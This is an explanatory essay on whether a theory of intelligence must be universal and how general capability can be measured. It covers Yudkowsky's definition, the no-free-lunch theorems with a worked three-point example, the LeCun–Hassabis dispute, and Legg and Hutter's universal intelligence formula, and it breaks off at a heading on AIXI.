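# Does a Theory of Intelligence Need to Be Universal, and How Can a System's General Power Be Measured?

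## What does it mean to call one system more generally capable than another?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long wanted machines that can do many kinds of work, including work that nobody prepared them for, rather than machines that do only one thing extremely well. For decades they have argued over how to define and measure that breadth, and over whether a theory of intelligence has to hold in every conceivable world.

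In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, contrasted specialized abilities with general ones. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can build what the other builds. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, only plays chess. A human can learn chess, and can also watch the bee and the beaver, see how each structure works, and build a dam with a honeycomb pattern for extra strength.

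She may well do all of this badly. Her dam could leak, and Deep Blue would easily beat her at chess. Skill is how well a system does at one task. General power is how well it achieves goals across many domains, including ones that nobody built it for, so a system can be very skilled and have almost no general power. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) give an extreme example in *Universal Intelligence*. They describe a simple program that keeps a table of which action brought a reward after which observation. Nine times in ten it repeats the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It would have no chance against Deep Blue at chess, but Legg and Hutter rank it higher because it can exploit some regularity in almost any setting, while Deep Blue misses even trivial regularities outside chess. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006)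 had already made the milder point that an intelligent agent need not be the best in any particular environment.

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". By optimization he means steering events towards outcomes that the system ranks highly. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes measuring this in bits, based on how improbable such a good outcome would otherwise be. He includes "cross-domain" to distinguish humans from more specialized optimizers such as bees. He includes "efficient" largely because of evolution, which works easily across domains, having produced both the bee and the beaver, but needs an enormous number of wasteful trials to do so.

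He also cares about breadth for a practical reason. A tiger can follow a fleeing man, spot him in hiding and wait under his tree. But if the man comes back with a tank, or just poisoned meat, the tiger will lose, because both are outside the domain in which it is good.

It is easy to call one system more general than another when it does at least as well in every domain, but that is rare. Bees make better honeycomb than humans do, so anyone who calls humans more general is weighing many domains against one. LessWrong's *Intelligence*, a wiki entry that explains Yudkowsky's definition, counts Kasparov as more intelligent than Deep Blue because he would win in almost any other "relevant" domain. That comparison depends heavily on which domains count as relevant, and somebody has to decide that.

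"Capable" is also ambiguous, since it can mean able to do a task now or able to learn it. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child, who learns quickly but can do very little yet, is as intelligent as an adult. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by which of these abilities they require, and also by scope, from anything at all to the important things that humans can do. One of the group, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for years a leading AI researcher at Meta, firmly favours learning. He holds that a system shows intelligence when it solves a new problem without prior training, and that stored knowledge and practised skills are no sign of it, as The Decoder reported in *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (May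 2026). Yudkowsky's human learns by watching, so a list of the skills she already has would leave out most of what sets her apart from the beaver.

### The basic terms

Suppose a woman has to get to work by nine on public transport. She is the agent, the system that chooses actions. The environment is whatever responds to those actions with observations and results, which here means the buses, trains, traffic and departures board. Her trip belongs to a domain, a family of tasks that share structure. This domain is getting across a city by public transport, so it includes a trip to the dentist but not cooking dinner.

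Suppose someone would rather arrive at 8:50 than at 9:10, and at 9:10 than at 9:40. This is a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worse to better without specifying how much better. *Order-theoretic optimization* names the two properties that make a ranking an ordering. One of any two different outcomes must rank above the other, and the comparisons must be transitive, so someone who prefers 8:50 to 9:10 and 9:10 to 9:40 must also prefer 8:50 to 9:40.

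An ordering is enough to judge how well a morning turned out, but often not enough to choose a plan. Suppose the bus always arrives at 9:10, while the train arrives at 8:50 on four days out of five and at 9:40 on the fifth. She can't decide which to take from her ranking of arrival times alone. She needs a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes and so also specifies how much better one is than another. If 8:50 is worth 10 to her, 9:10 worth 7 and 9:40 worth 0, the train averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 and beats the bus at 7. A colleague with the same ordering should take the bus if he values 9:10 at 9 because a small delay hardly matters to him, and values the other two times as she does.

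The zero and the unit of these numbers are arbitrary. If we multiply all of hers by 5 and add 3, the outcomes are worth 53, 38 and 3. The train now averages 43 against 38 for the bus, and she still chooses the train. The larger numbers don't make her any better at commuting, so we can't compare two agents simply by which one collects more utility.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later attempt to make Yudkowsky's idea precise, allows preferences in either form and treats them as separate from beliefs about what each action will lead to. Legg and Hutter instead put the goal into the environment, which sends the agent a reward signal along with its observations. In their example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the player should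 always guess one. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up 81 per cent of the time, and an intelligent player will notice after some rounds and switch to guessing two. Nobody has to explain the goal, because the player can learn it from the winnings. The commuter receives no such outside signal, so an observer has to infer from her behaviour what she wants.

### Three meanings of "universal"

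Much of the argument about universality comes from using the word "universal" for a theory, an ability and a way of scoring. Flight, Yudkowsky's favourite comparison, shows the difference. The equations for lift are a universal theory because they apply to a pigeon, an airliner and a thrown brick. Universal competence would be the ability to fly anywhere, even where there is no air, and no winged aircraft has it. A universal measure would rank aircraft impartially, without giving extra weight to cargo capacity or agility because the judge happens to need one of them. Engineers use the lift equations without believing that an aeroplane could fly in a vacuum, and they rank aeroplanes by how much they can carry when they need to move freight.

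The same distinctions apply to intelligence. Legg and Hutter want a concept that applies to all kinds of systems, whatever their senses, goals or hardware. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) wants the word to mean the same thing when people compare two AI agents as when they compare two humans. Neither kind of universality requires a system that succeeds everywhere. Yudkowsky offers one definition for bees, machines and people while granting that no mind could do well in every possible universe. In his account, humans deal with fairly simple processes in orderly worlds.

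Legg and Hutter also want their measure of intelligence to be impartial. They complain that an ordinary intelligence test reflects its makers' culture and values in its choice of puzzles and the weight each puzzle gets. Their own measure scores an agent's ability to achieve goals across all computable environments, and they claim it avoids this bias because it is based on the general theory of computation. Someone could accept their framework of agents and environments but still prefer to weight medicine above chess because medicine matters more to people. A person who accepts the impartial measure could also expect every real system to score poorly on it.

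In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly disagreed about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun said on a podcast that it does not, because humans are specialised and only seem general to themselves. His example was chess, which people play terribly compared with machines because they lack the memory to search the tree of possible moves. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he held that a brain is roughly a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

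Hassabis has a point. Being poor at chess shows that humans lack universal competence, but it doesn't change how they compare with bees. His own claim is weaker than it sounds, though, because it assumes "enough time and memory", which no person has. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, and answer that even if brains were, real people's limited memory, time and attention would let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

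The same paper then makes a mistake of its own when it rejects Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, arguing that no finite system could perform strongly across so vast a set of environments. This objection is reasonable if the definition is a goal for the field, as Goldfeder and colleagues treat it, but it has little force if the definition is a measure. Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent a score, including one that acts at random, and those scores can be compared even if no real system comes near the top.

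### What a definition has to do

Chen takes his approach to judging definitions of intelligence from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced a similar confusion over "probability". Carnap thought that when scientists replace a vague everyday concept with an exact one, the replacement isn't right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory. He judged candidates by their similarity to the everyday concept, exactness, fruitfulness for further science and simplicity. Chen imagines defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres. This definition is exact and simple, but it is useless because it has nothing to do with what people mean by the word.

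Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, gives a more specific list of requirements. He wants a definition to separate function from form. The Turing test, which a machine passes if judges cannot tell its conversation from a human's, does not do this. Similarly, anything that nobody can distinguish from a bird will surely fly, but this does not help someone design an aeroplane. Legg and Hutter add that a machine would have to fake typing errors and slow arithmetic to pass the Turing test.

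Yudkowsky also wants a quantitative measure of intelligence. To work out how far a design falls short of flying, an engineer has to be able to calculate lift, not just know that flight means leaving the ground. Yudkowsky is less confident that intelligence can be quantified this way. He admits that once he accounts for resources, he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which some pairs of minds have no definite ranking.

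IQ tests do give numbers, but he rejects them as parochial. He imagines the Wright brothers working with a "Fly-Q" score that took the average pigeon as its norm and included measures of wingspan. Legg and Hutter have a related worry about IQ, which places a person relative to a population. Machines in a population would differ by orders of magnitude, and the population would change with every advance in technology.

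Another item on the list is that a definition should allow comparison between agents that want different things. Average utility cannot provide this because its numbers are arbitrary, as the commuter's were. Yudkowsky would also like to recognise intelligence by observation, without assuming he knows the goal. This needs some discipline, since an observer can always invent a goal to fit the result. For example, an observer could claim that a lottery machine wanted to draw 6-39-45-46-48-36 and succeeded, but this would not show that the machine was intelligent.

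Finally, a measure of intelligence should give credit for creative shortcuts, which are moves that the writers of a test's rules left out. Suppose a tester measures intelligence by chess results. The test is easy to run because the rules settle beforehand which moves count and what winning is. If a losing player grabs the opponent's queen off the board, the arbiter records a loss. In real life there is often no arbiter, and Yudkowsky would call the same move creative. He points out that Kasparov could have beaten Deep Blue by kicking it off the table. To give credit for such moves, the tester would have to consider an endless range of outcomes that the rules of chess leave out.

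The tester would also need to know the player's goal. A player who grabs the queen has failed if she wants to win by the rules, but has done rather well if she only wants to corner the opponent's king by any means. A tester who uses chess scores to compare players assumes that they all have the same goal.

Yudkowsky would like an operational test but gives it up because it conflicts with these other demands. He treats his definition as an ideal that practical methods can approximate. Legg and Hutter defend the same choice by using randomness as an example. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes some fixed set of tests, anyone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. They prefer to keep the definition strong and look for better tests. Goldfeder and colleagues object that a definition nobody can measure is hardly a definition, and they favour measuring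 how fast a system adapts to new tasks. That metric also has the missing-queen problem, because somebody has to specify what counts as completing each task.

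## Must a theory of intelligence work in every possible world?

LeCun and Hassabis disagree about whether general intelligence exists, but both accept the no-free-lunch theorems. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved that no search method does better than any other on average over all possible problems. If the same is true of minds, then no mind can be good at everything, which raises the question of whether a theory of intelligence can hold in every possible world.

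### What Wolpert and Macready proved

Suppose a farmer takes soil samples to find the most fertile spot in a field. Each spot is a point in the search, and its fertility is the point's value. The problem is the function that assigns a value to every point. The farmer doesn't know this function, but he can use the values he has seen so far to decide where to dig next. A search method is any rule for making that decision, including picking at random.

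The theorem assumes that there are finitely many points and possible values, which is always true on a digital computer. It also assumes that we count only the new points a method evaluates, not repeat visits, and that we judge the method by the values it finds, ignoring computing time. Finally, it assumes that we average over every possible function, weighting each equally.

Write *a* for the search method, *f* for the function, *m* for the number of different points the method checks, and *d* for the list of values it finds. Wolpert and Macready showed that the sum

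Σ_f P(d | f, m, a)

is the same for every method *a*. So any score that depends only on *d* has the same average for all methods.

Averaged over all functions, hill climbing and hill descending find high values equally often, and neither does better than checking points at random. Most people would expect hill climbing to do better, because it moves to the highest neighbouring point while hill descending moves to the lowest.

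### A case small enough to check by hand

Three points, A, B and C, each have the value 0 or 1, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions. We write 011 for the function with 0 at A, 1 at B and 1 at C. A searcher may check two points and succeeds if she finds a 1.

Whichever point she checks first, four of the eight functions have a 1 there. In the other four she sees a 0. She may use that 0 to choose her next point, but it doesn't help her, because each unchecked point has a 1 in exactly two of those four functions. So she succeeds in 4 + 2 = 6 of the eight functions. This is true of every method, including one designed to avoid 1s.

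Now suppose she knows that the values never decrease from A to C. That leaves only 000, 001, 011 and 111. If she checks C first, she finds a 1 in three of the four, and the other function has no 1. If she checks A and B instead, she finds a 1 in only two.

| Values at A, B, C | Never decreases? | Finds a 1 at A or B? | Finds a 1 at C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | yes | no | no |
| 001 | yes | no | yes |
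| 011 | yes | yes | yes |
| 111 | yes | yes | yes |
| 010 | no | yes | no |
| 100 | no | yes | yes |
| 101 | no | yes | yes |
| 110 | no | yes | yes |
| **Total** | | **6 of 8** | **6 of 8** |

In the lower half of the table, which covers the functions that decrease somewhere, checking A and B succeeds every time, while checking C and A fails once. Both columns have to add up to six, so whatever a method gains on some functions it must lose on the others.

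Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives a general rule for calculating a method's expected performance. We multiply the probability P(f) of each function f by the method's performance on that function, then add up the results. If the four non-decreasing functions each have probability 1/4 and the rest have probability 0, starting at C scores 3/4 and checking A and B scores 2/4. A method does well overall when it performs well on the more probable functions, and Wolpert and Macready call this being "aligned" with the problems.

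Knowing that the world has some structure isn't enough to favor one search over another. Suppose the searcher knows that exactly one point has a 1, so the function is 001, 010 or 100. This rules out five of the eight possible functions. But checking any two points still finds the 1 in two of the three remaining cases, so she has no reason to prefer one pair to another.

*Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, describes a sharpened theorem that accounts for the difference between these examples. All methods tie on a finite set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is "closed under permutation", meaning that shuffling any function's values among the points always gives another function in the set. The set of functions with exactly one 1 is closed under permutation, but the set of non-decreasing functions is not, because swapping the last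 two values of 001 gives 010, which goes up and then down.

Few sets of functions are closed under permutation. Of the 255 non-empty sets we can form from the eight functions, only 15 are, and Igel and Toussaint report that the share becomes negligible for larger problems. They also think the classes of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed under permutation. So some methods almost certainly beat others on real problems.

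This doesn't tell us which methods those are. Methods can also tie when the functions are not equally likely. For example, if each point independently has a 1 with probability 0.9, checking any two different points finds at least one 1 with probability 0.99. Wolpert and Macready also prove that methods tie when we average over all the ways of assigning probabilities to functions. So it's true that the real world isn't uniform, but that alone isn't a reason to use a particular algorithm.

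According to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014), the no-free-lunch theorems fail for functions on the real numbers, apart from a few extreme cases. This matters less in practice because computers store every number with a limited number of digits.

### From search to learning

Wolpert proved similar results for learning, which involves predicting values that nobody has checked yet. In the three-point case, a learner who has seen 0 at A and 0 at B knows that the function is either 000 or 001. If both are equally likely, predicting 0 at C is no better than predicting 1, so the two zeros are no evidence about C. These mathematical results are related to David Hume's worry about whether past experience gives us any reason to expect the future to resemble it.

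Wolpert gives the example of cross-validation, the standard way to choose between learning methods. A scientist holds back part of her data, trains each method on the rest, and picks the one that best predicts the part she held back. A colleague does the same but picks the method that predicts worst. Averaged over all possible functions, the colleague does as well as she does on new data. Wolpert says it is hard to imagine a scientist who would work as the colleague does. He concludes that scientists must be assuming that some kinds of world are more likely than others, though he finds this assumption very hard to write down.

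He then applies the idea to science as a whole. The points are all the ways of setting up an experiment, the values are the outcomes, and the function is the physical laws of a universe. A scientist who produces better theories than another in some universes produces worse ones in the rest. This holds even if every experiment so far would have come out the same in all of those universes.

This is less damaging than it sounds because, as *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) points out, equal weighting puts the vast majority of the weight on functions that are random or nearly so. There are 2^100 ways to assign 0 or 1 to a hundred points, but fewer than 2^80 descriptions shorter than 80 bits. So fewer than one function in a million can be shortened by more than a fifth. Almost all the rest can be conveyed only by more or less listing their values, and a learner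 who fails to predict such a list has missed very little.

The theorems hold even if our world favours simple functions. Wolpert rightly points out that a preference for short programs is just another assumption about P(f), and is consistent with the theorems. He also insists that the theorems give no support to the uniform distribution. Success requires assumptions that fit the world, but in a world with regularities, a learner whose assumptions fit those regularities could still succeed across a great many domains.

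Yudkowsky takes this position, dismissing the vast majority of possible universes as "maximum-entropy heat baths", with everything mixed evenly and nothing to predict. He accepts that humans specialise, and are better at throwing spears than at writing computer programs. But he describes their domain as "not too complicated processes in low-entropy lawful universes", rather than the savanna where they evolved. In his view, humans learn whole new domains much as a beaver might learn to chew a new kind of wood. If he could write out a person's prior, the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence, he could describe more exactly the universes in which that person can operate.

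His claim about universes goes beyond what Wolpert and Macready proved in 1997. The searcher in their theorems only looks things up, whereas a mind acts, changes its surroundings and can die from a mistake. His version is better read as an analogy with the theorems than as a consequence of them. But he uses it only to concede that minds have limits, which would be reasonable to concede without any theorem.

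*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a harsher argument: any claim to general learning assumes some structured range of tasks, stated or not, and the claim is no longer universal once someone specifies that range. This is correct, and it is useful to ask anyone who claims to have built a general learner what range they assume. But the tasks found in lawful universes are themselves a structured range. That range includes chess, medicine and dam building, and somebody who can learn all of these has most of what people want from a general learner.

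### LeCun, Hassabis and the Turing machine

In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun based his case on the theorems. He said there can "never be a completely general intelligence", because any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently, and that by any measure of complexity, almost everything is random and only a tiny number of things are simple. Yet he also said he had no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, including science. His objection was to the word "general". He had called AGI "kind of a misnomer" in an earlier talk in Paris, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribed.

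When Hassabis answered LeCun in December 2025, he disputed the lesson LeCun drew from chess but not the mathematics. The "target distribution" in his concession, as The Decoder reported it, is Wolpert's P(f) under another name. On chess, Hassabis found it amazing that humans, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented the game at all, along with science and the 747.

The two men agreed more about the technology than their quarrel suggests. A month later at Davos, Hassabis said existing AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and LeCun said large language models were not a path to it, as Fortune (2026) reported. They later disagreed more plainly about the timetable. In May 2026 Hassabis said AGI was possible within five years, while LeCun remained unconvinced, according to The Decoder. But neither claims that a mind could master every possible problem in limited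 time, or denies that machines could match humans in every domain.

Hassabis also appeals to Turing machines. A Turing machine follows a fixed, finite list of rules and has an unlimited tape to write on. Alan Turing showed that a single such machine can run any program if someone writes the program on its tape. A person with enough paper and time could do the same by hand. So could a laptop with unlimited memory, but nobody thinks this makes a laptop intelligent. Being able to run any program doesn't include being able to find the right program for a new problem. Hassabis's stronger claim, about learning anything computable, depends on having enough time, memory and data.

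Those allowances are why the no-free-lunch theorems don't refute Hassabis. A searcher who may check all three points finds a 1 in seven of the eight functions, whatever order she uses, and the eighth has no 1 to find. The choice of method matters only when she can't check every point, which in practice is nearly always. A function of just 100 yes-or-no inputs has 2^100 points, and checking them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. Hassabis may well be right about what a brain could learn in principle, but that is almost no guide to what one can learn in a lifetime. His examples of chess and the 747 are much better evidence of human breadth, because people actually created both.

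Some critics reject the comparison with computers altogether. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) disputes the argument that brains are physical systems, that physical systems are computable, and that a computer can therefore in principle do whatever a brain does. It argues that AGI is impossible because building it would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. If this is right, it counts against attempts to copy a brain. But it has no bearing on how broad human intelligence is, and a machine could also become broad without copying a brain.

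### The case for specialisation

In February 2026, Goldfeder, LeCun and two co-authors argued at length against generality. They argued that human intelligence is specialised, that the usual definitions of AGI fail, and that the field should aim for something other than AGI.

They begin with Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time, and say that he is not actually good at chess. He is good by human standards, but it isn't especially hard to write a program that plays much better. They use this example to argue against the idea that humans are general because they can specialise in anything. Carlsen has taken human specialisation in chess the furthest, and he still plays far below what is possible.

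This does show that people can learn a task without getting near the best possible performance. However, the paper's "objective" standard is only another comparison, with today's programs in place of other people. By the same reasoning, today's best programs would be bad at chess if a new program easily beat them. The example also fits poorly with the paper's main claim, that humans adapt incredibly well "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address", because nobody evolved to play chess. If that range includes chess, calculus and aircraft design, it is very wide, even if we call it specialised. The paper also mentions echolocation, which some animals can do well and humans can't. But humans have built sonar, just as people who were not superhuman chess players built Deep Blue. Whether that counts as human ability depends on whether we let people use their tools.

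The paper next argues that a system with a fixed amount of energy will do better at a few tasks if it concentrates on them, because dividing the energy among infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. Goldfeder and colleagues present this as a restatement of the no-free-lunch theorem, but it is a separate argument. Wolpert and Macready deliberately ignored how much computation a search uses, and their result would hold for a searcher with unlimited energy that could check only a few points.

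The resource argument is also weaker than it looks because it leaves out what tasks have in common. Suppose a builder has 100 units of effort and 50 tasks. An even split gives each task 2 units. But if all the tasks involve reading, she can spend 60 units on reading and divide the other 40 evenly, so each task benefits from 60.8 units. A specialist who spends all 100 on one task will still beat her at it but will be hopeless at the other 49. Even if the list of tasks is endless, each can get a fixed share of her effort above zero. She could give half to the first, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on. A good learner also need not prepare for every task in advance, and can spend effort on the ones that turn up.

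The paper concedes that training on several tasks helps when they share structure, but hurts when they compete for a model's capacity or pull its training in different directions. Which happens is an empirical matter, and the best evidence in the paper favours specialised systems. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, made its dramatic gains through training and design aimed at that one problem. LeCun told Manyika that the models that work well for proteins are still specialised, though he hopes for more generic ones.

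The paper's slogan, drawn from such cases, is that the AI that folds our proteins should not also fold our laundry. It adds that a combined system would not match the protein specialist unless it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each task to a different part of itself. The paper counts existing large models that route their inputs this way as evidence for specialisation. But to a user, a system that sends each job to the right specialist still does both jobs, just as a hospital with separate heart and eye surgeons is still a general hospital.

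They reply to Hassabis that they are not confusing two ideas, because they deny that humans have either universal intelligence or general intelligence in his sense. They add that people feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. People can indeed handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, but that fraction comes from counting every function equally, an assumption Wolpert warned readers not to take as a picture of the world. In the example with a hundred points, fewer than one function in a million had a short description, but that leaves room for about a trillion trillion functions, so a mind that could learn only those could still learn a great deal. The remark about blind spots is harder to answer. We can't list the useful problems that nobody has thought of, so our sense of our own breadth is poor evidence.

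### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

The paper proposes Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to useful tasks outside the human domain. The paper measures SAI by how quickly a system learns new skills. Goldfeder and colleagues also reject François Chollet's view that progress needs a human benchmark, since systems can overtake people through self-play or large-scale simulation without imitating them.

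The proposal has advantages. It doesn't treat human abilities as a ceiling, and it doesn't involve testing a system on an endless list of skills. But the paper requires a definition to be feasible, consistent and assessable, and SAI has trouble meeting each requirement.

"Any task humans can do" covers a huge range, from proteins to laundry. A single trained system that excelled at all of it would conflict with the paper's own argument about finite resources. The definition makes more sense if we separate the learning method from the trained systems it produces. One broad method could produce both a protein specialist and a laundry specialist. That is a sensible engineering plan, and it may be what the authors have in mind, since they favour systems made of specialised modules. But the learning method would then be general in the sense Hassabis was defending, except that his version allowed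 unlimited time and memory.

The scope also shifts within the paper. The abstract's goal is a system that can exceed humans at anything *important* that we can do, while the formal definition covers any task. Outside the human domain, the term "utility" is meant to exclude an infinite set of useless tasks, but the authors say they have not defined it precisely. They mention economic value and agreement within society as candidates and leave the choice to others. Without a precise definition, nobody can say which tasks a system must learn, so nobody can work out its speed across them. That speed also depends on what the system knew beforehand, which complicates any comparison.

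The authors therefore favour self-supervised learning, in which a system trains itself by predicting hidden parts of its data, and world models, which predict what would follow from an action. They distrust language models that produce text one token, or word fragment, at a time, because errors build up. If each step goes wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* steps are all correct is (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of 1 per cent, this is about 37 per cent for 100 steps and less than 1 per cent for 500. But the formula assumes that every error is permanent, and a system that can notice and fix its mistakes may finish a long task despite making many.

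Published replies to the paper have mostly been informal. A March 2026 blog post, *Immediate Thoughts*, accepts that human intelligence is specific and that AGI has no good objective definition, but disagrees with the paper about specialisation. *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a column in Machine Learning Times that first appeared in Forbes, was warmer. Its author discussed the paper on a show he co-hosts after Philippe Wyder, one of the paper's authors, got in touch. Neither reply tests the idea independently. It would help to measure how fast different systems learn a set of new tasks and check whether the specialists learn faster.

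### What a builder needs

Someone who wants to build a broadly capable machine could look for laws of intelligence that hold in every possible world, look for a learner that suits our world, or skip the theory and try things until something works.

Some laws hold in every world. Wolpert's rule for multiplying the two lists is one, since it is true however likely each problem is. In that sense a theory of intelligence can be universal even though no intelligent system is, just as the equations for lift apply even to objects that cannot fly. But a builder can learn from the rule only that her method must match her problems, not what those problems are like.

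The General Problem Solver, an AI program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built in the 1950s, shows how little a universal scheme may achieve by itself. LeCun told Manyika that Newell and Simon thought they could solve any problem if they could state it as a search and recognise a good solution. They missed that the search is usually far too long. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 10 cities has 181,440 possible routes, and with 20 cities he has about 60 million billion. The scheme covers both cases equally well, but it is nearly useless for the larger one unless someone adds knowledge about which routes are worth trying.

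So the builder needs a learner that matches our world, and it would help her to know which features of our world make learning possible. The Poggio Lab at MIT has proposed a two-part answer. The first part, "sparse compositionality", roughly means that complicated things are built up from simple parts, each of which depends on only a few others. This is meant to explain why the world is learnable at all. The second, "genericity", concerns the shape of the learning problem and is meant to explain why simple algorithms find good solutions. Such a theory would apply only to worlds with the right structure, but that is not a drawback for someone who builds machines in one of those worlds.

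A theory of intelligence is also an attempt to explain successes that have already happened. Large language models surprised even people who had backed the idea behind them. LeCun had promoted self-supervised learning for years, but he expected it to succeed with video, and had spent at least ten years trying to predict what happens next in video clips. He told Manyika that he was surprised by how well a simple form of prediction works for text. If one of the field's leading figures did not foresee that the method would succeed first with text, the engineers who built these models can't have been following an agreed theory of intelligence.

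Wolpert and Macready had already described how researchers fit algorithms to a class of problems without anyone writing down how probable each problem is. Through years of trial and error, researchers have found algorithms for the travelling salesman problem that suit the versions that interest them. Machine-learning researchers do much the same when they test models on unseen data and keep whichever scores best. Even this rests on an assumption about the world, as Wolpert's example of the perverse scientist showed, but nobody seriously disputes that assumption.

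Theory is still useful. The builders of language models relied on a good deal of mathematics about computation, statistics and how to adjust a network to reduce its errors. Trial and error also reveals a match only where somebody has tried it. Wolpert and Macready warn against generalising from good results on a few sample problems. LeCun gives the example of language models that seem amazingly smart but seem to lack basic knowledge when a question falls outside their training.

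He also has an explanation for why prediction worked better for text than for video. There is a finite number of possible words, so a model can give each one a probability of coming next. Nobody knows how to do this for all the possible next frames of a video, and most of the details in a frame are unpredictable anyway. He proposes having the system predict a simplified description of the scene and ignore the individual pixels. This theory is about words and pictures and isn't meant to hold in every possible world, but it gives builders something specific to try next.

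## Can one formula score an agent across all computable environments?

LeCun's advice about text and video suits a builder who knows what kind of data her system will process. Legg and Hutter wanted a score for any agent, whatever environment it is in. Their formula adds up the agent's expected reward in every environment a computer could simulate, giving less weight to more complicated environments.

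### Building the measure

In each cycle of observation and action, the agent gets a reward between 0 and 1. Adding up these rewards to compare agents is difficult because some earn early and others late, so the ranking can depend on how many cycles are counted. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, and another that explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, before it discovers how to earn 1.0 every time. The quick agent leads by about 90 to 36 after 100 cycles, but the explorer leads by about 936 to 900 after 1,000.

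Researchers usually handle this by discounting, or shrinking a reward by a fixed percentage for every cycle the agent must wait. At 5 per cent per cycle, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it is ten cycles away and about 0.004 at a hundred, so the agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter didn't want to build in any such limit, because some task will always require planning further ahead. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

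They instead admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. For example, an environment might pay up to 1/2 for the agent's first action, 1/4 for its next, 1/8 for the one after, and so on. An agent's value in an environment is then its expected total reward,

V = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …),

which always lies between 0 and 1.

One drawback is that half the available reward in the example depends on an action the agent takes before it has learned anything. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008), the AI researcher Bill Hibbard objects that lucky early choices in simple environments may count for more than good choices in very difficult ones.

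The measure covers every computable environment with bounded total reward. An environment is computable if a program can work out the probability of each observation and reward. A coin toss qualifies, although no program can predict the result. Legg and Hutter left out uncomputable environments because nobody could run a test in one. They point out that no known law of physics is uncomputable in this sense.

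There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same positive weight, because the weights would add up to infinity. To choose unequal weights, Legg and Hutter used Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, an intelligence test might ask what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, and 58 would be marked wrong, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and 58 for k = 1 to 5.

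Following Occam's razor doesn't guarantee success. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner gives a player $10 each time she says "yes". In the thirteenth round she has good reason to say "yes" again, but when she does, the questioner shoots her. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might have said "no" and survived. Legg and Hutter still think "yes" was the intelligent answer, and they want a measure that rewards such answers on average.

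The formula measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long random string almost always has high complexity. The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so defining K requires choosing one universal computer, called the reference machine.

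Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. This matches the probability of writing a program by tossing a coin for each bit. An environment μ with complexity K(μ) gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), and the universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score above 1.

A very complex environment can still be easy, for example if it gives the agent full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity anyway, because Occam's razor is about how simply a world can be described, not how easy it is to earn reward there.

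The formula ranks simple learners sensibly. The table-keeping agent that Legg and Hutter placed above Deep Blue can't learn to alternate between two actions because it ignores its own last action, but an agent that remembers two steps can learn this. Both do badly in a playground slide environment, where resting at the bottom earns a small immediate reward and climbing earns nothing until the ride down, which earns much more. An agent that looks two rewards ahead learns to climb. Each addition helps in some environments and generally raises the score.

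Some critics cite the no-free-lunch theorems against Legg and Hutter's formula. Legg and Hutter reply that it doesn't weight all environments equally. Unequal weights alone don't guarantee that agents will get different scores, but these weights favour environments with short descriptions, where the past is often a guide to the future. Hibbard instead considers environments that have a finite number of states and never repeat one, and gives equal weight to all those of the same size. He shows that every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards, which is 0.5 if the rewards are 0 and 1.

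### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

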